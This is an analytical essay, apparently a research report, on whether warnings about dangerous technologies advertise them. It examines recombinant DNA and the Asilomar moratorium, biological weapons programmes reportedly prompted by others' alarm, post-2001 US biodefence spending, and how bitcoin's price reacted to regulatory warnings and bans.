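Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and on 28 June 1971 her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but consulted other scientists and suspended the work that winter.

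In April 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA, and she and a colleague worked it out within days. An enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco left matching sticky ends on any DNA it cut, so the pieces joined readily. In early June Mertz used the method to make a recombinant molecule. She might have become the first person to clone a gene, but she sterilised the material instead. That November Boyer agreed to collaborate with Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who studied plasmids, and by March 1973 they had joined DNA from two plasmids and got bacteria to copy the result.

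Yi argues that the halt in Berg's laboratory inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer an opportunity. The halt probably didn't delay the field much. Mertz had her molecules nine months before Cohen and Boyer succeeded, but her experiment might not have worked. Boyer recalled in the Science History Institute's recorded symposium *The Emergence of Biotechnology* (1997) that he had spent the summer of 1972 trying something similar with a related plasmid, and that it was "a total failure".

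The halt more clearly affected who did the work. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had watched Mertz give up her experiment, and chose frog DNA for his own because it seemed much less likely to alarm anyone. By October 1973 he, Boyer and Cohen had shown that bacteria could copy the frog DNA and transcribe it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. This was a strong sign of feasibility, since it suggested that bacteria could be used to make drugs.

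### A patent application during the moratorium

Boyer had described the first plasmid experiments at a conference in June 1973, where the audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The chairs also made their letter to the Academy public (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. On 26 July 1974 its members and several colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published what became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or genes from animal viruses, and to think carefully before cloning other animal DNA. They also called for government guidelines and an international conference. Some scientists disliked the proposal, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer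 1995).

By then Stanford was already pursuing a patent. On 20 May 1974 the *New York Times* had reported Morrow's result in an article about bacterial factories that might supply insulin to diabetics. The article described the technique's benefits but did not discuss hazards. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read it and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Cohen submitted his invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter. MIT Technology Review's *The Birth of Biotech* (2000) credits a newspaper clipping, possibly this article, with helping to create the industry.

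David Baltimore, who learned of Morrow's experiment as a member of Berg's committee on the hazards, did help to get the article written by telling the *Times* reporter about it. This is the most direct link between the warning and the business, but it is weak, because Reimers would probably have heard about the work soon anyway. Morrow's paper came out that same month, and on the day of the article Stanford issued a press release in which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said the technique might completely change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics.

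Stanford filed the application in November 1974, which by Harris's account was a week before the deadline. The moratorium was in force, and Berg was preparing the conference that would decide whether to lift it. On 10 February 1975 Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on a discussion with the university's biochemists, who were worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They had considered abandoning the patent.

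The conference opened two weeks later at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts company representatives and 16 journalists among the about 150 people who attended. Yi reports Cobb's argument that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that the meeting would have looked like an attempt to get some rules in place, however poor, so that the moratorium could end and the researchers could profit from the patent. An organiser from Stanford therefore kept quiet, and most participants never learned how much money might be at stake. Robert Helling, who had co-authored one of the key papers, did know, and asked Cohen about the patent application at the meeting, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

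Berg probably did not stay silent out of greed. He had reservations about patenting academic work, was not one of the inventors, and was upset that they had beaten his group. The episode shows that commercial interest in the technique came from inside Stanford before the conference, so the conference cannot have created it. The conference also did little to publicise the patent.

The patent named only Cohen and Boyer. Morrow and Helling refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Helling wrote that even the narrowest list of inventors should include Morrow, Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis. Yi concludes that suspending some experiments made it harder to settle who had invented what. Mertz, who took the danger seriously enough to stop, got no legal credit, although her 1972 work later complicated the patent. She left for England after her doctorate and wanted nothing more to do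 with recombinant DNA. Stanford licensed the technique to any company that would pay. The price was $10,000 plus a percentage, according to an interview with the philanthropist Mary Lasker published by Columbia University Libraries (2006). The university eventually earned hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The rules and a way around them

At Asilomar, the scientists replaced the moratorium with containment rules that varied with the estimated risk. They put the DNA of humans, animals and other complex organisms in the highest category because they knew little about how it behaved. Cohen, Lederberg and James Watson voted against the organisers' statement. Baltimore had kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was by then secretly applying the same science to weapons.

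The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in July 1976. Scientists had to follow them to keep their NIH grants, but they did not bind private companies. Opposition to the research grew anyway. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium that year. In March 1977 protesters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington, and members of Congress were soon debating bills to regulate laboratories. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978.

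| Year | Warnings and rules | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Pollack objects to Mertz's experiment; Berg suspends the work | Three founders start Cetus to make chemicals and antibiotics with microbes |
| 1974 | Berg letter (July) | Cohen's invention disclosure (June); Stanford's patent application (November) |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference (February) | Patent Office provisionally accepts most of the claims on the process (March) |
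| 1976 | NIH guidelines (July); Cambridge moratorium | Genentech founded (April); $100,000 from Kleiner Perkins |
| 1977 | Bills in Congress; Cambridge lifts its moratorium | Genentech announces its first hormone from bacteria (December) |
| 1978 | NIH begins to relax the guidelines | Genentech makes insulin (September); contract with Eli Lilly |
| 1980 | Further relaxation | Genentech's share sale, about $36 million (October) |
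| 1981 | Further relaxation | Cetus's share sale, $108 million; Amgen raises $18.9 million |

The guidelines affected which company produced insulin first. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and his group eventually destroyed the clones. Cloning the natural human gene required a maximum-containment laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two DNA chemists at a hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. The strictest rules applied to unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, which a synthetic gene did not contain.

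Riggs recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". At the Science History Institute, Boyer instead emphasized that synthetic DNA had impressed him since an earlier project with Riggs and Itakura, and that he had insisted on recruiting them immediately. These accounts could both be accurate. The group began with somatostatin, a hormone smaller than insulin, for which NIH had turned down Riggs's grant application, and then made insulin. Yi argues that without Asilomar someone else might have won the race.

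### What the founders and investors said

The best evidence that publicity attracted investors comes from Boyer. Robert Swanson, the young venture capitalist who founded Genentech with him, later told Boyer that he had listed people named in news about genetic engineering and telephoned them in alphabetical order. Boyer was the first to say yes. Much of that news must have concerned the moratorium and Asilomar, although Boyer did not say so. Baltimore and Berg, who had both signed the 1974 letter, come before Boyer in the alphabet, but he did not say whether Swanson had tried them.

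Other versions give the newspapers a smaller role. Kleiner Perkins' *Herb Boyer*, the investment firm's own account, says Swanson was already following Cohen's and Boyer's research. Harris describes him as intrigued by the revenue the new science might bring, and dates the meeting to mid-1975, a few months after Asilomar. Genentech's *Our Founders* dates it to 1976 and adds that nobody had yet recognised the technology's commercial potential. The second claim cannot be right, because the *New York Times* had described that potential in 1974 and Lobban in 1969.

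Boyer said he had agreed because the science was ready. Researchers could by then recombine DNA, read its sequence and synthesise it chemically. He gave much the same explanation in an account for the Shaw Prize. He also needed money for his laboratory, and had been thinking since 1974 about making insulin in bacteria. He mentioned regulation only in passing.

William Rutter, a San Francisco biochemist who co-founded Chiron in 1981, had tried to interest the drug company Abbott in genetic engineering around 1975. Abbott had plenty of news about the subject, but Rutter failed to persuade it and resigned as its consultant. The controversy over the insulin clones made him think harder about risks and benefits, and helped turn him towards a vaccine for hepatitis B. A symposium in 1981 finally pushed him into business, because he found a crowd of patent lawyers and investment bankers there targeting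 one product after another, including his vaccine.

George Rathmann, the first chief executive of Amgen, became excited in January 1980, when scientists at Biogen announced that they had cloned interferon, a protein that many hoped would be a powerful drug. A *Fortune* article about Biogen then persuaded him that a company run by scientists would be a wonderful place to work. His investors wanted to multiply their money tenfold in five to seven years. Abbott, which had failed to build a programme of its own, invested $5 million. People there told Rathmann they hoped to get some technology or a good return or, failing that, to take over Amgen cheaply. None of them cited the hazards as a reason to invest. Rathmann worried that regulators might block drugs made with recombinant DNA, so Amgen's early projects also included chemicals, diagnostics and animal health.

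### Publicity, delay or protection

Investors put very little money into recombinant DNA between 1974 and 1977, when the alarm was greatest, which suggests that the alarm did not advertise the technique to them. Swanson and Boyer each put $500 into Genentech, and Kleiner Perkins paid $100,000 for a quarter of the company. Cetus had existed since 1971, with money from Standard Oil, but did not take up recombinant DNA until after Genentech was founded. The large sums came in 1980 and 1981, after Genentech had made insulin and Biogen had cloned interferon. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1980 that companies could patent engineered organisms. The National Humanities Center's *Genentech* describes the "speculative frenzy" that followed Genentech's share sale, and Rathmann counted more than 100 new companies within 12 to 18 months of Amgen's start. The $108 million that Cetus raised alone equaled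 about 7% of what American drug companies had spent on research in 1980.

Publicity could still have had a large effect by prompting a small investment. Rathmann was sure that Genentech's share sale had made it easier for Amgen to raise money. If newspaper coverage of the moratorium led Swanson to Boyer, part of the later boom depended on that coverage. But Eli Lilly had Genentech and Rutter's university group competing to make insulin, and Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard was also trying to make it. Without Genentech, one of the others would probably have succeeded somewhat later, and investors would have had a similar success to copy.

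Public research money is harder to trace. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, chiefly from NIH and the National Science Foundation. He gives no annual figures. Scientists therefore depended for funding on the agency that wrote the rules, which helps explain why they mostly obeyed them.

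Walters also gives the most direct estimate of the delay. He thinks Asilomar and the NIH committee probably set research back by two or three years "at the most". He does not show how he reached this figure, and he might be expected to favour a low one because he had helped to run the system and considered it a success. The moratorium itself lasted only seven months and covered only some experiments, but Fredrickson complained that the rules which replaced it severely limited research, including research that could have shown whether the dangers were real. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, thought NIH was too slow to relax the rules. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, the dispute wore Berg out, and he worried about what it would do to human genetics.

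The rules were not always to blame for slow progress. Berg and Singer acknowledge that useful products took longer than scientists at Asilomar had predicted, but attribute this to the difficulty of the experiments. Genentech moved quickly even while the guidelines were at their strictest, going from its founding to bacterial insulin in under two and a half years. The rules were a heavier burden on groups that worked with natural genes. Yi reports that the Cambridge dispute led Gilbert's team to clone rat genes in a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain. Harris says that the city's moratorium also explains why Biogen had no laboratories of its own at first, but he dates the end of the moratorium to 1977, the year before Gilbert co-founded the company.

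Many scientists think that the warning helped the field by keeping Congress out. Berg and Singer argue that open debate built support for a measured approach, that the country avoided restrictive national legislation, and that officials could loosen the guidelines as evidence accumulated. The historian Susan Wright is much more critical but largely agrees about the purpose. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she calls Asilomar a political event designed to support an earlier decision to leave safety to voluntary NIH controls. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers this model of self-regulation the meeting's real legacy, and organisers of later moratoria in biology have looked back to it.

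Investors seem to have benefited. Rutter said that companies became attractive in the early 1980s partly because Senator Edward Kennedy's bill to regulate DNA research had failed and the guidelines had gradually been relaxed. Rathmann said that Amgen never needed the NIH committee's approval, because the rules had loosened by the time it had products. The warning also helped Stanford defend its patent. In June 1976 Cohen told critics at a symposium that the university would require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. He was less confident in private, and told Reimers that he would not object if Stanford dropped the patent.

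But Congress was considering legislation largely because scientists had raised the alarm. Fredrickson thought scientists had put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. The warning protected the industry only if politicians would otherwise have become alarmed later, with no guidelines in place. That is plausible, since Shapiro and Beckwith had worried the public about genetic engineering before anyone had recombined DNA, and Pollack would hardly have kept quiet if Mertz had gone ahead. The best evidence comes from Cambridge, which ended its moratorium by writing the NIH guidelines into a local ordinance. Without them, the council would have had to write its own rules or keep the ban.

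## Biological weapons programmes prompted by others' fears

Publicity about the dangers of recombinant DNA brought in little money from investors, most of whom were looking for medicines. People looking for weapons might have paid closer attention, and Bostrom mainly had them in mind when he described attention hazards. Al-Qaeda, the Soviet Union and imperial Japan all supposedly started or expanded biological weapons programmes because of other people's alarm, though the evidence for this ranges from a private memo to hearsay.

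### Al-Qaeda and the computer in Kabul

After the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years*, which Cullison and Higgins published on 31 December 2001, described hundreds of files, some of which referred to al-Qaeda as "the company".

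One file was a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that although such weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying about how simple they were to make. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* confirms that the sentence was in the *Journal*'s original coverage, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* prints a longer extract.

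This is strong evidence of what interested Zawahiri, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. He had understood that the weapons were dangerous, but the claim that they were easy to make was what caught his attention.

Zawahiri probably exaggerated how little al-Qaeda had known. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure the group formalised early in that decade included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda's leaders already wanted such weapons, so, as Bostrom's argument would suggest, the warnings probably steered them towards a particular weapon rather than creating the ambition.

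It is not clear which warnings Zawahiri meant. He may have meant a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that that much anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Someone allegedly found a photograph of this in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet is right, an actual attack did more than any warning to prompt that interest, although the attack also gave American officials a reason to issue warnings. Peter Klein, a producer at the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, told WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that "the enemy" meant him and other reporters who covered bioterrorism. His report on smallpox can't have been responsible, because CBS first broadcast it in October 2000, eighteen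 months after the memo.

Atif and Zawahiri started their project in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, which suggests they believed what they had heard about how easy it would be. They hired a Pakistani microbiologist, who complained about money and reported that he could not get what he needed. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, who worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

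American investigators later concluded that they had underestimated the project. The WMD Commission's *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, part of a 2005 review of American intelligence, describes a well-organised programme at several sites that had run for two years before the attacks of September 2001. The commission also found that al-Qaeda had no large-scale biological capability and noted doubts about how reliable some of the reporting was. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, considered the programme methodical and professional, but told the press that the scientists had apparently not produced a working weapon by the time they fled (Deccan Herald). The warnings therefore probably brought forward an attempt to build a weapon, but it failed, partly because the work was harder than those who issued the warnings had suggested.

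### The Soviet Union's second programme

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, its leaders decided to build a much larger one that would use genetic engineering. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), which draws on a longer history he wrote with Milton Leitenberg, the new programme became by far the biggest in the world and ran for more than 20 years in violation of international law. Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), dates the programme's approval to the end of 1971. A few months later, the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

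The Western debate about recombinant DNA began too late to have started the programme. Mertz did not make her recombinant molecule until June 1972, and the Berg letter and the Asilomar conference came later. Of the biologists' warnings, only Shapiro and Beckwith's, in November 1969, was early enough. Their work did reach Soviet biologists. Aleksandr Baev, who helped to found a pioneering Soviet laboratory of molecular biology in 1972, recalled that the result in their *Nature* paper had caught his attention, as had the news that Congress had given American geneticists $10 million. He did not mention their warning.

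Soviet biologists had good reason to worry about falling behind. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the state had banned the teaching of genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, whom the historian Anthony Rimmington considers the most brilliant Soviet scientist of his generation in genetic engineering, had the influence to change this. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's top political body.

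Zilinskas says that Ovchinnikov and his colleagues decided to "play the military card". In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Party's Central Committee that the country needed to apply the new biology to weapons, and that this would take a long commitment and a great deal of state money. He supposedly modelled this on a physicist's memorandum to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Zilinskas dates that memorandum to 1938, which is hard to believe, since fission was discovered only at the very end of that year. Flyorov's 1942 letter would fit the description better.

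Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support for the programme. Several added that he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and direct money to the scientists he favoured.

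His main ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme. Some officials in the defence ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because the weapons had little military use, and this may have strengthened Smirnov's critics. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to companies and universities. The KGB later told scientists in the secret laboratories much the same thing.

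American intelligence may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to believe that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian, has described how a double agent passed Moscow false reports of one. Soviet leaders stepped up their own programme in January 1973, at about the time these reports arrived. They had already approved the expansion by then, so the deception could have enlarged the programme but did not start it.

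Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and Western fear of genetic engineering is not one of them. Western science mattered because it gave Soviet biologists something to catch up with, and institutional ambition seems to have mattered most. But a warning did help persuade the Soviet government. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov told it that a rival would probably build a terrible weapon, as Frisch and Peierls had told the British government in 1940. Frisch and Peierls believed what they wrote, but Ovchinnikov may not have cared whether his warning was true.

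The evidence for all this is only moderately good. The official documents remain classified, and the scientists who talked lacked the clearance to see how their leaders made the decision. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum, had only heard about it from friends at the Academy. The testimony about Ovchinnikov's influence is consistent, but what he told the Politburo, and how much his listeners believed, must largely be inferred.

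### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Shiro Ishii was a Japanese army doctor who led Unit 731, which killed prisoners in medical experiments and attacked Chinese cities with disease. He supposedly got the idea of developing germ weapons from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, reasoning that if governments feared such weapons enough to ban them, they must be worth having. *Unit 731*, on the popular history site TheCollector, presents this as fact.

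The reasoning is plausible, since a reader can infer from a ban that other governments take a weapon seriously. The Protocol also left considerable room for someone who drew that conclusion to develop the weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *1925 Geneva Protocol* explains that the treaty prohibits the use of such weapons in war, which does not rule out developing them.

But nobody seems to have a document in which Ishii says this. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, mentions the claim in one sentence, beginning "It is said that", and names no source. Tsuneishi is a leading specialist who spent three decades on the subject, so he would probably have cited good evidence if it existed.

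The dates are also weak evidence that the Protocol prompted Ishii's work. His laboratory opened in Tokyo in 1932, seven years after the Protocol, with the approval of senior army officers. In between, he spent two years visiting research facilities in Europe and America, which could equally well have interested him in the subject. Japan had also just occupied Manchuria, where he could experiment on prisoners in secret. The oldest official document on Unit 731 that Tsuneishi knew of is an army memo of April 1936 about strengthening Japanese forces in Manchuria.

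The ban would also have been a poor guide to whether biological weapons worked. It began as an agreement about gas, and bacteria were added because Poland insisted, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). In 1941 Ishii told a superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". The following year more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died, mostly of cholera, after entering an area their own side had attacked with biological weapons, and the army's general staff lost confidence in the weapons.

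By comparison, the first Soviet programme began in 1928, the year the Protocol came into force, but Zilinskas links it to the epidemics that had devastated Russian armies and to the harm German gas had done to Russian troops. Soviet officers did not need a treaty to learn that disease could destroy an army, and an army doctor like Ishii would hardly have needed one either. The story about the Protocol could be true, but it is hearsay and therefore very weak evidence.

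### American biodefence after 2001

Officials like Cohen wanted to persuade Americans to prepare for an attack. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a study of hospital preparedness, reports that from the mid-1990s about 120 large cities shared tens of millions of dollars a year in federal money for training and equipment. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax, which infected 22 people, five of whom died.

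Funding rose quickly. On 10 January 2002 President Bush signed a bioterrorism bill worth $2.9 billion (*Giants on Clay Feet*). In June the government provided another $4.6 billion, largely for medicines, vaccines and the security of water supplies, and in January 2003 Bush proposed $6 billion more for vaccines and treatments. *Biosurveillance* cites a government count of almost $32 billion for biodefence and disease surveillance from the attacks to 2007. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* gives a later estimate of about $79 billion for civilian biodefence since 2001. Comparing these totals with the figure from the 1990s exaggerates the increase, because the earlier figure covers only help for cities, but it was clearly very large.

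Some of the money went into laboratories. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, lists two national and nine regional high-security laboratories among the projects funded after the attacks. In 2007 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the number of laboratories at the highest biosafety level had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. At the next level down, 1,362 laboratories had registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by 2008 (The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*).

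Critics argued that this spending increased the danger it was supposed to reduce, because every new laboratory gives more people access to dangerous organisms and creates another place for an accident. *Biodefense 'gold rush' raising concerns as labs rapidly increase* (2008) reported worries about poorly trained staff, weak oversight and the deliberate release of pathogens. That August the FBI alleged that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence institute was solely responsible for the anthrax letters, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary of GAO testimony. No court tested the allegation. If it is correct, an insider carried out the attack that led to the biodefence boom. He had access before the boom, so his case shows that insiders can be dangerous but not that the new laboratories caused harm.

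The money also bought a good deal of protection. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that Project BioShield, the main federal programme for buying such drugs, added 11 new products to the national emergency stockpile and acquired tens of millions of doses. Watson and Watson (2017) note in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that federal programmes since 2001 have also helped local health services prepare for natural epidemics and other disasters. The National Institutes of Health said that the country had too few high-security laboratories to develop the vaccines and treatments it needed (GAO).

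There is excellent evidence that spending and the number of laboratories grew, but much weaker evidence that warnings caused the growth. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) says that the expansion began in the 1990s, after warnings but before the anthrax letters, and accelerated after the attack. The earlier warnings may have mattered by giving officials plans they could fund quickly, but the attack, which killed five people, seems to have prompted far more spending than years of warnings had. Whether the new laboratories made Americans safer overall is harder to judge. GAO found in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for assessing their combined risk, and reported in 2013 that nobody had assessed how many the country needed.

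## Cryptocurrency: official warnings, bans and the price of bitcoin

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, appeared in 2009. A cryptocurrency is a digital currency in which a network of computers, rather than a bank, keeps the records. Bitcoin trades day and night, so economists can compare its price just before and just after a warning. There is no such record for the Berg letter, because nobody could buy shares in recombinant DNA in 1974. Officials have warned that criminals use cryptocurrencies, that fraudsters exploit them, that buyers may lose everything, and that the currencies could one day threaten financial stability.

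Some of these warnings contain much more information than others about what the technology can do. A senator who complains that bitcoin lets people buy drugs in secret is also telling the public that it works, while a regulator who warns that bitcoin may become worthless gives no feasibility signal. Price is an imperfect measure of investment, because someone who buys a bitcoin usually pays its previous owner rather than a developer. But a high price rewards miners, who process transactions in return for new bitcoins, and it attracts programmers and entrepreneurs.

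### The Silk Road publicity of June 2011

Silk Road was a website where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. On 1 June 2011 the gossip and news site Gawker described it in detail. On 5 June two senators, Charles Schumer and Joe Manchin, said the authorities should shut it down, as Gormley (2011) reported in *Senators target Internet narcotics*. Schumer called bitcoin "an online form of money laundering", according to the Technology Liberation Front (2011), a technology policy blog. On 8 June bitcoin reached a record $31.91.

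Bitcoin's price had been climbing for two months. Popper's *The true history of Bitcoin's seedy ties to Silk Road* describes a libertarian radio programme whose host discussed Silk Road in March and thought it could be bitcoin's "killer application". Roger Ver, an entrepreneur living in Tokyo, heard the recording a month later and sent $25,000 to Mt. Gox, then the main bitcoin exchange. Over three days his purchases helped push the price from $1.89 to $3.30. Bitcoin Magazine's *Anniversary of the Great Bubble of 2011* (2012) attributes the rise instead to mainstream attention, including mentions in *Forbes* and *Time*.

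Bitcoin cost less than $1 in early April and a little under $10 when the Gawker article appeared, so it had been rising by about a third every week. At that rate it would have cost about $13 on 8 June, but it reached almost $32. Something that week pushed the price far above its trend, although bubbles often rise fastest just before they burst.

The Gawker article is a more likely cause of the jump in bitcoin's price than the senators' warning. The price passed $10 the day after the article and $15 before the senators spoke, while more than a thousand people a day were registering on Silk Road. It then roughly doubled by 8 June, but the Gawker story was still spreading, so nobody can say how much the senators contributed to that rise. As American Banker's *Senators Seek To Shut Down Silk Road Site* pointed out, their letter to the Justice Department barely mentioned bitcoin and did not ask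 anyone to shut bitcoin down. Newspaper readers may have got a different impression from headlines such as Reuters' *Senators seek crackdown on Bitcoin currency*. One Silk Road vendor told The Daily Dot that the publicity "was great for business", but he sold drugs and had no special knowledge of who was buying bitcoin.

The Gawker article was also a news report, and only the senators were trying to raise an alarm. Both the article and the senators told the public that people were already using bitcoin for something they could not easily do with a bank card. Many readers also came to believe that bitcoin payments were untraceable, which Fortune (2021) notes was wildly wrong. Exaggerating the danger may therefore have attracted buyers whom an accurate account would have put off.

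The effect on the price did not last. Bitcoin soon crashed to $10.25, and later in June the price on Mt. Gox briefly fell to one cent, which BitMEX Research links to the exchange's incompetence. By 18 November bitcoin cost $2.14, much less than before the article. Search interest also faded and did not reach a new high until the next bubble, in April 2013, when Google searches peaked at nearly four times their June 2011 level, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Rising prices lead people to look bitcoin up, and their interest also raises the price, so we cannot tell from the searches which came first.

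The publicity may have had a more lasting effect on who worked on bitcoin. Popper reports that many programmers who later became central to it first heard of it during those days, though they had little interest in buying drugs online. Bitcoin Magazine's article, written a year later, says the community gained most of its members around the time of the bubble. Some of them would surely have found bitcoin anyway, since *Forbes* and *Time* had already mentioned it.

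### General warnings and binding rules

An event study compares prices just after many announcements with what they would normally have been, so it can help show what warnings usually do, which one episode cannot. For *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018), Auer and Claessens of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, collected 151 news reports about regulation from January 2015 to June 2018. They sorted the reports by subject and marked each as good or bad for cryptocurrencies. They then measured how bitcoin's price changed from two days before the news to eight days after, compared with days without news. The table gives the estimates from their slightly updated version, *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (2020).

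| News | Change in bitcoin's price over ten days, approximate % | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Better legal status (a ban counts as the reverse) | +17.3 | 3.5 |
| Stricter rules on exchanges or money laundering | −7.7 | 2.1 |
| Tighter limits on links with banks and regulated markets | −5.8 | 1.8 |
| General warning to the public | −1.1 | 1.5 |

Rules that restricted what people could do with bitcoin lowered its price, but general warnings had no detectable effect. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly −4% to +2% for the effect of warnings. If warnings had regularly advertised bitcoin and raised its price by 5% within a week, the study should have detected it.

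That range is probably too narrow, because the ten-day windows overlap, so neighbouring observations share most of their price movements. The method would also miss anyone who heard about bitcoin from a warning and bought some a year later. General warnings were the most common kind of news in the sample, so by 2018 one more could hardly have introduced many people to bitcoin, though the first few might have introduced more.

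Binding decisions could move prices sharply. In March 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected a fund that would have let people invest in bitcoin through the stock market, and bitcoin's price dropped 16% in the five minutes around the announcement. Saggu, Ante and Kopiec later found significant losses for the cryptocurrencies that the SEC named as securities, a label that brings stricter rules.

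Studies of trading volume disagree more. Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach examined dozens of regulatory actions in six jurisdictions and report that almost none measurably changed trading volume, either locally or worldwide (*The Dog that Didn't Bark*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They concede that a few outright bans did affect activity in the countries that imposed them (*Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?*, The Regulatory Review, 2020). *Crypto market responses to digital asset policies* (Copestake, Furceri and Gonzalez-Dominguez, 2023) studies bans using data from 116 countries. Trading fell by up to 55% in the week after a ban was announced. After the strictest bans, it stayed lower for the next three months, mainly because institutional investors traded less.

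*Do Cryptocurrency Markets Differentiate Infrastructure from Regulatory Shocks?* (Farzulla, 2026) gives a good reason to treat such results with caution. The study compared 24 regulatory events between 2019 and 2025 with 26 events that affected the technology or the exchanges, such as hacks. Relative to their normal returns, six cryptocurrencies lost an average of 9.3% around the regulatory events and 0.6% around the others. Chance could easily have produced this difference, because the sample was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 19 percentage points.

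Farzulla had earlier reported that the technical events raised volatility more than five times as much as the regulatory ones, and that the difference was highly significant. But the test behind that result treated the six currencies as independent pieces of evidence, even though they mostly rise and fall together. In simulations with no real difference between the two kinds of event, the test found a significant difference 35% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Event studies of AI stocks can have the same flaw, because those stocks also tend to move together.

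### Chinese bans, Jamie Dimon and Warren Buffett

Bitcoin's supporters often say that attacks make it stronger. On 24 September 2021 China declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal, and Bobby Lee, who was promoting bitcoin wallets, tweeted that a Chinese ban was always a great catalyst for a rising market. Fortune reported that bitcoin fell by as much as 8.9% that day, to about $40,700, but was back above $43,000 by the following Monday morning.

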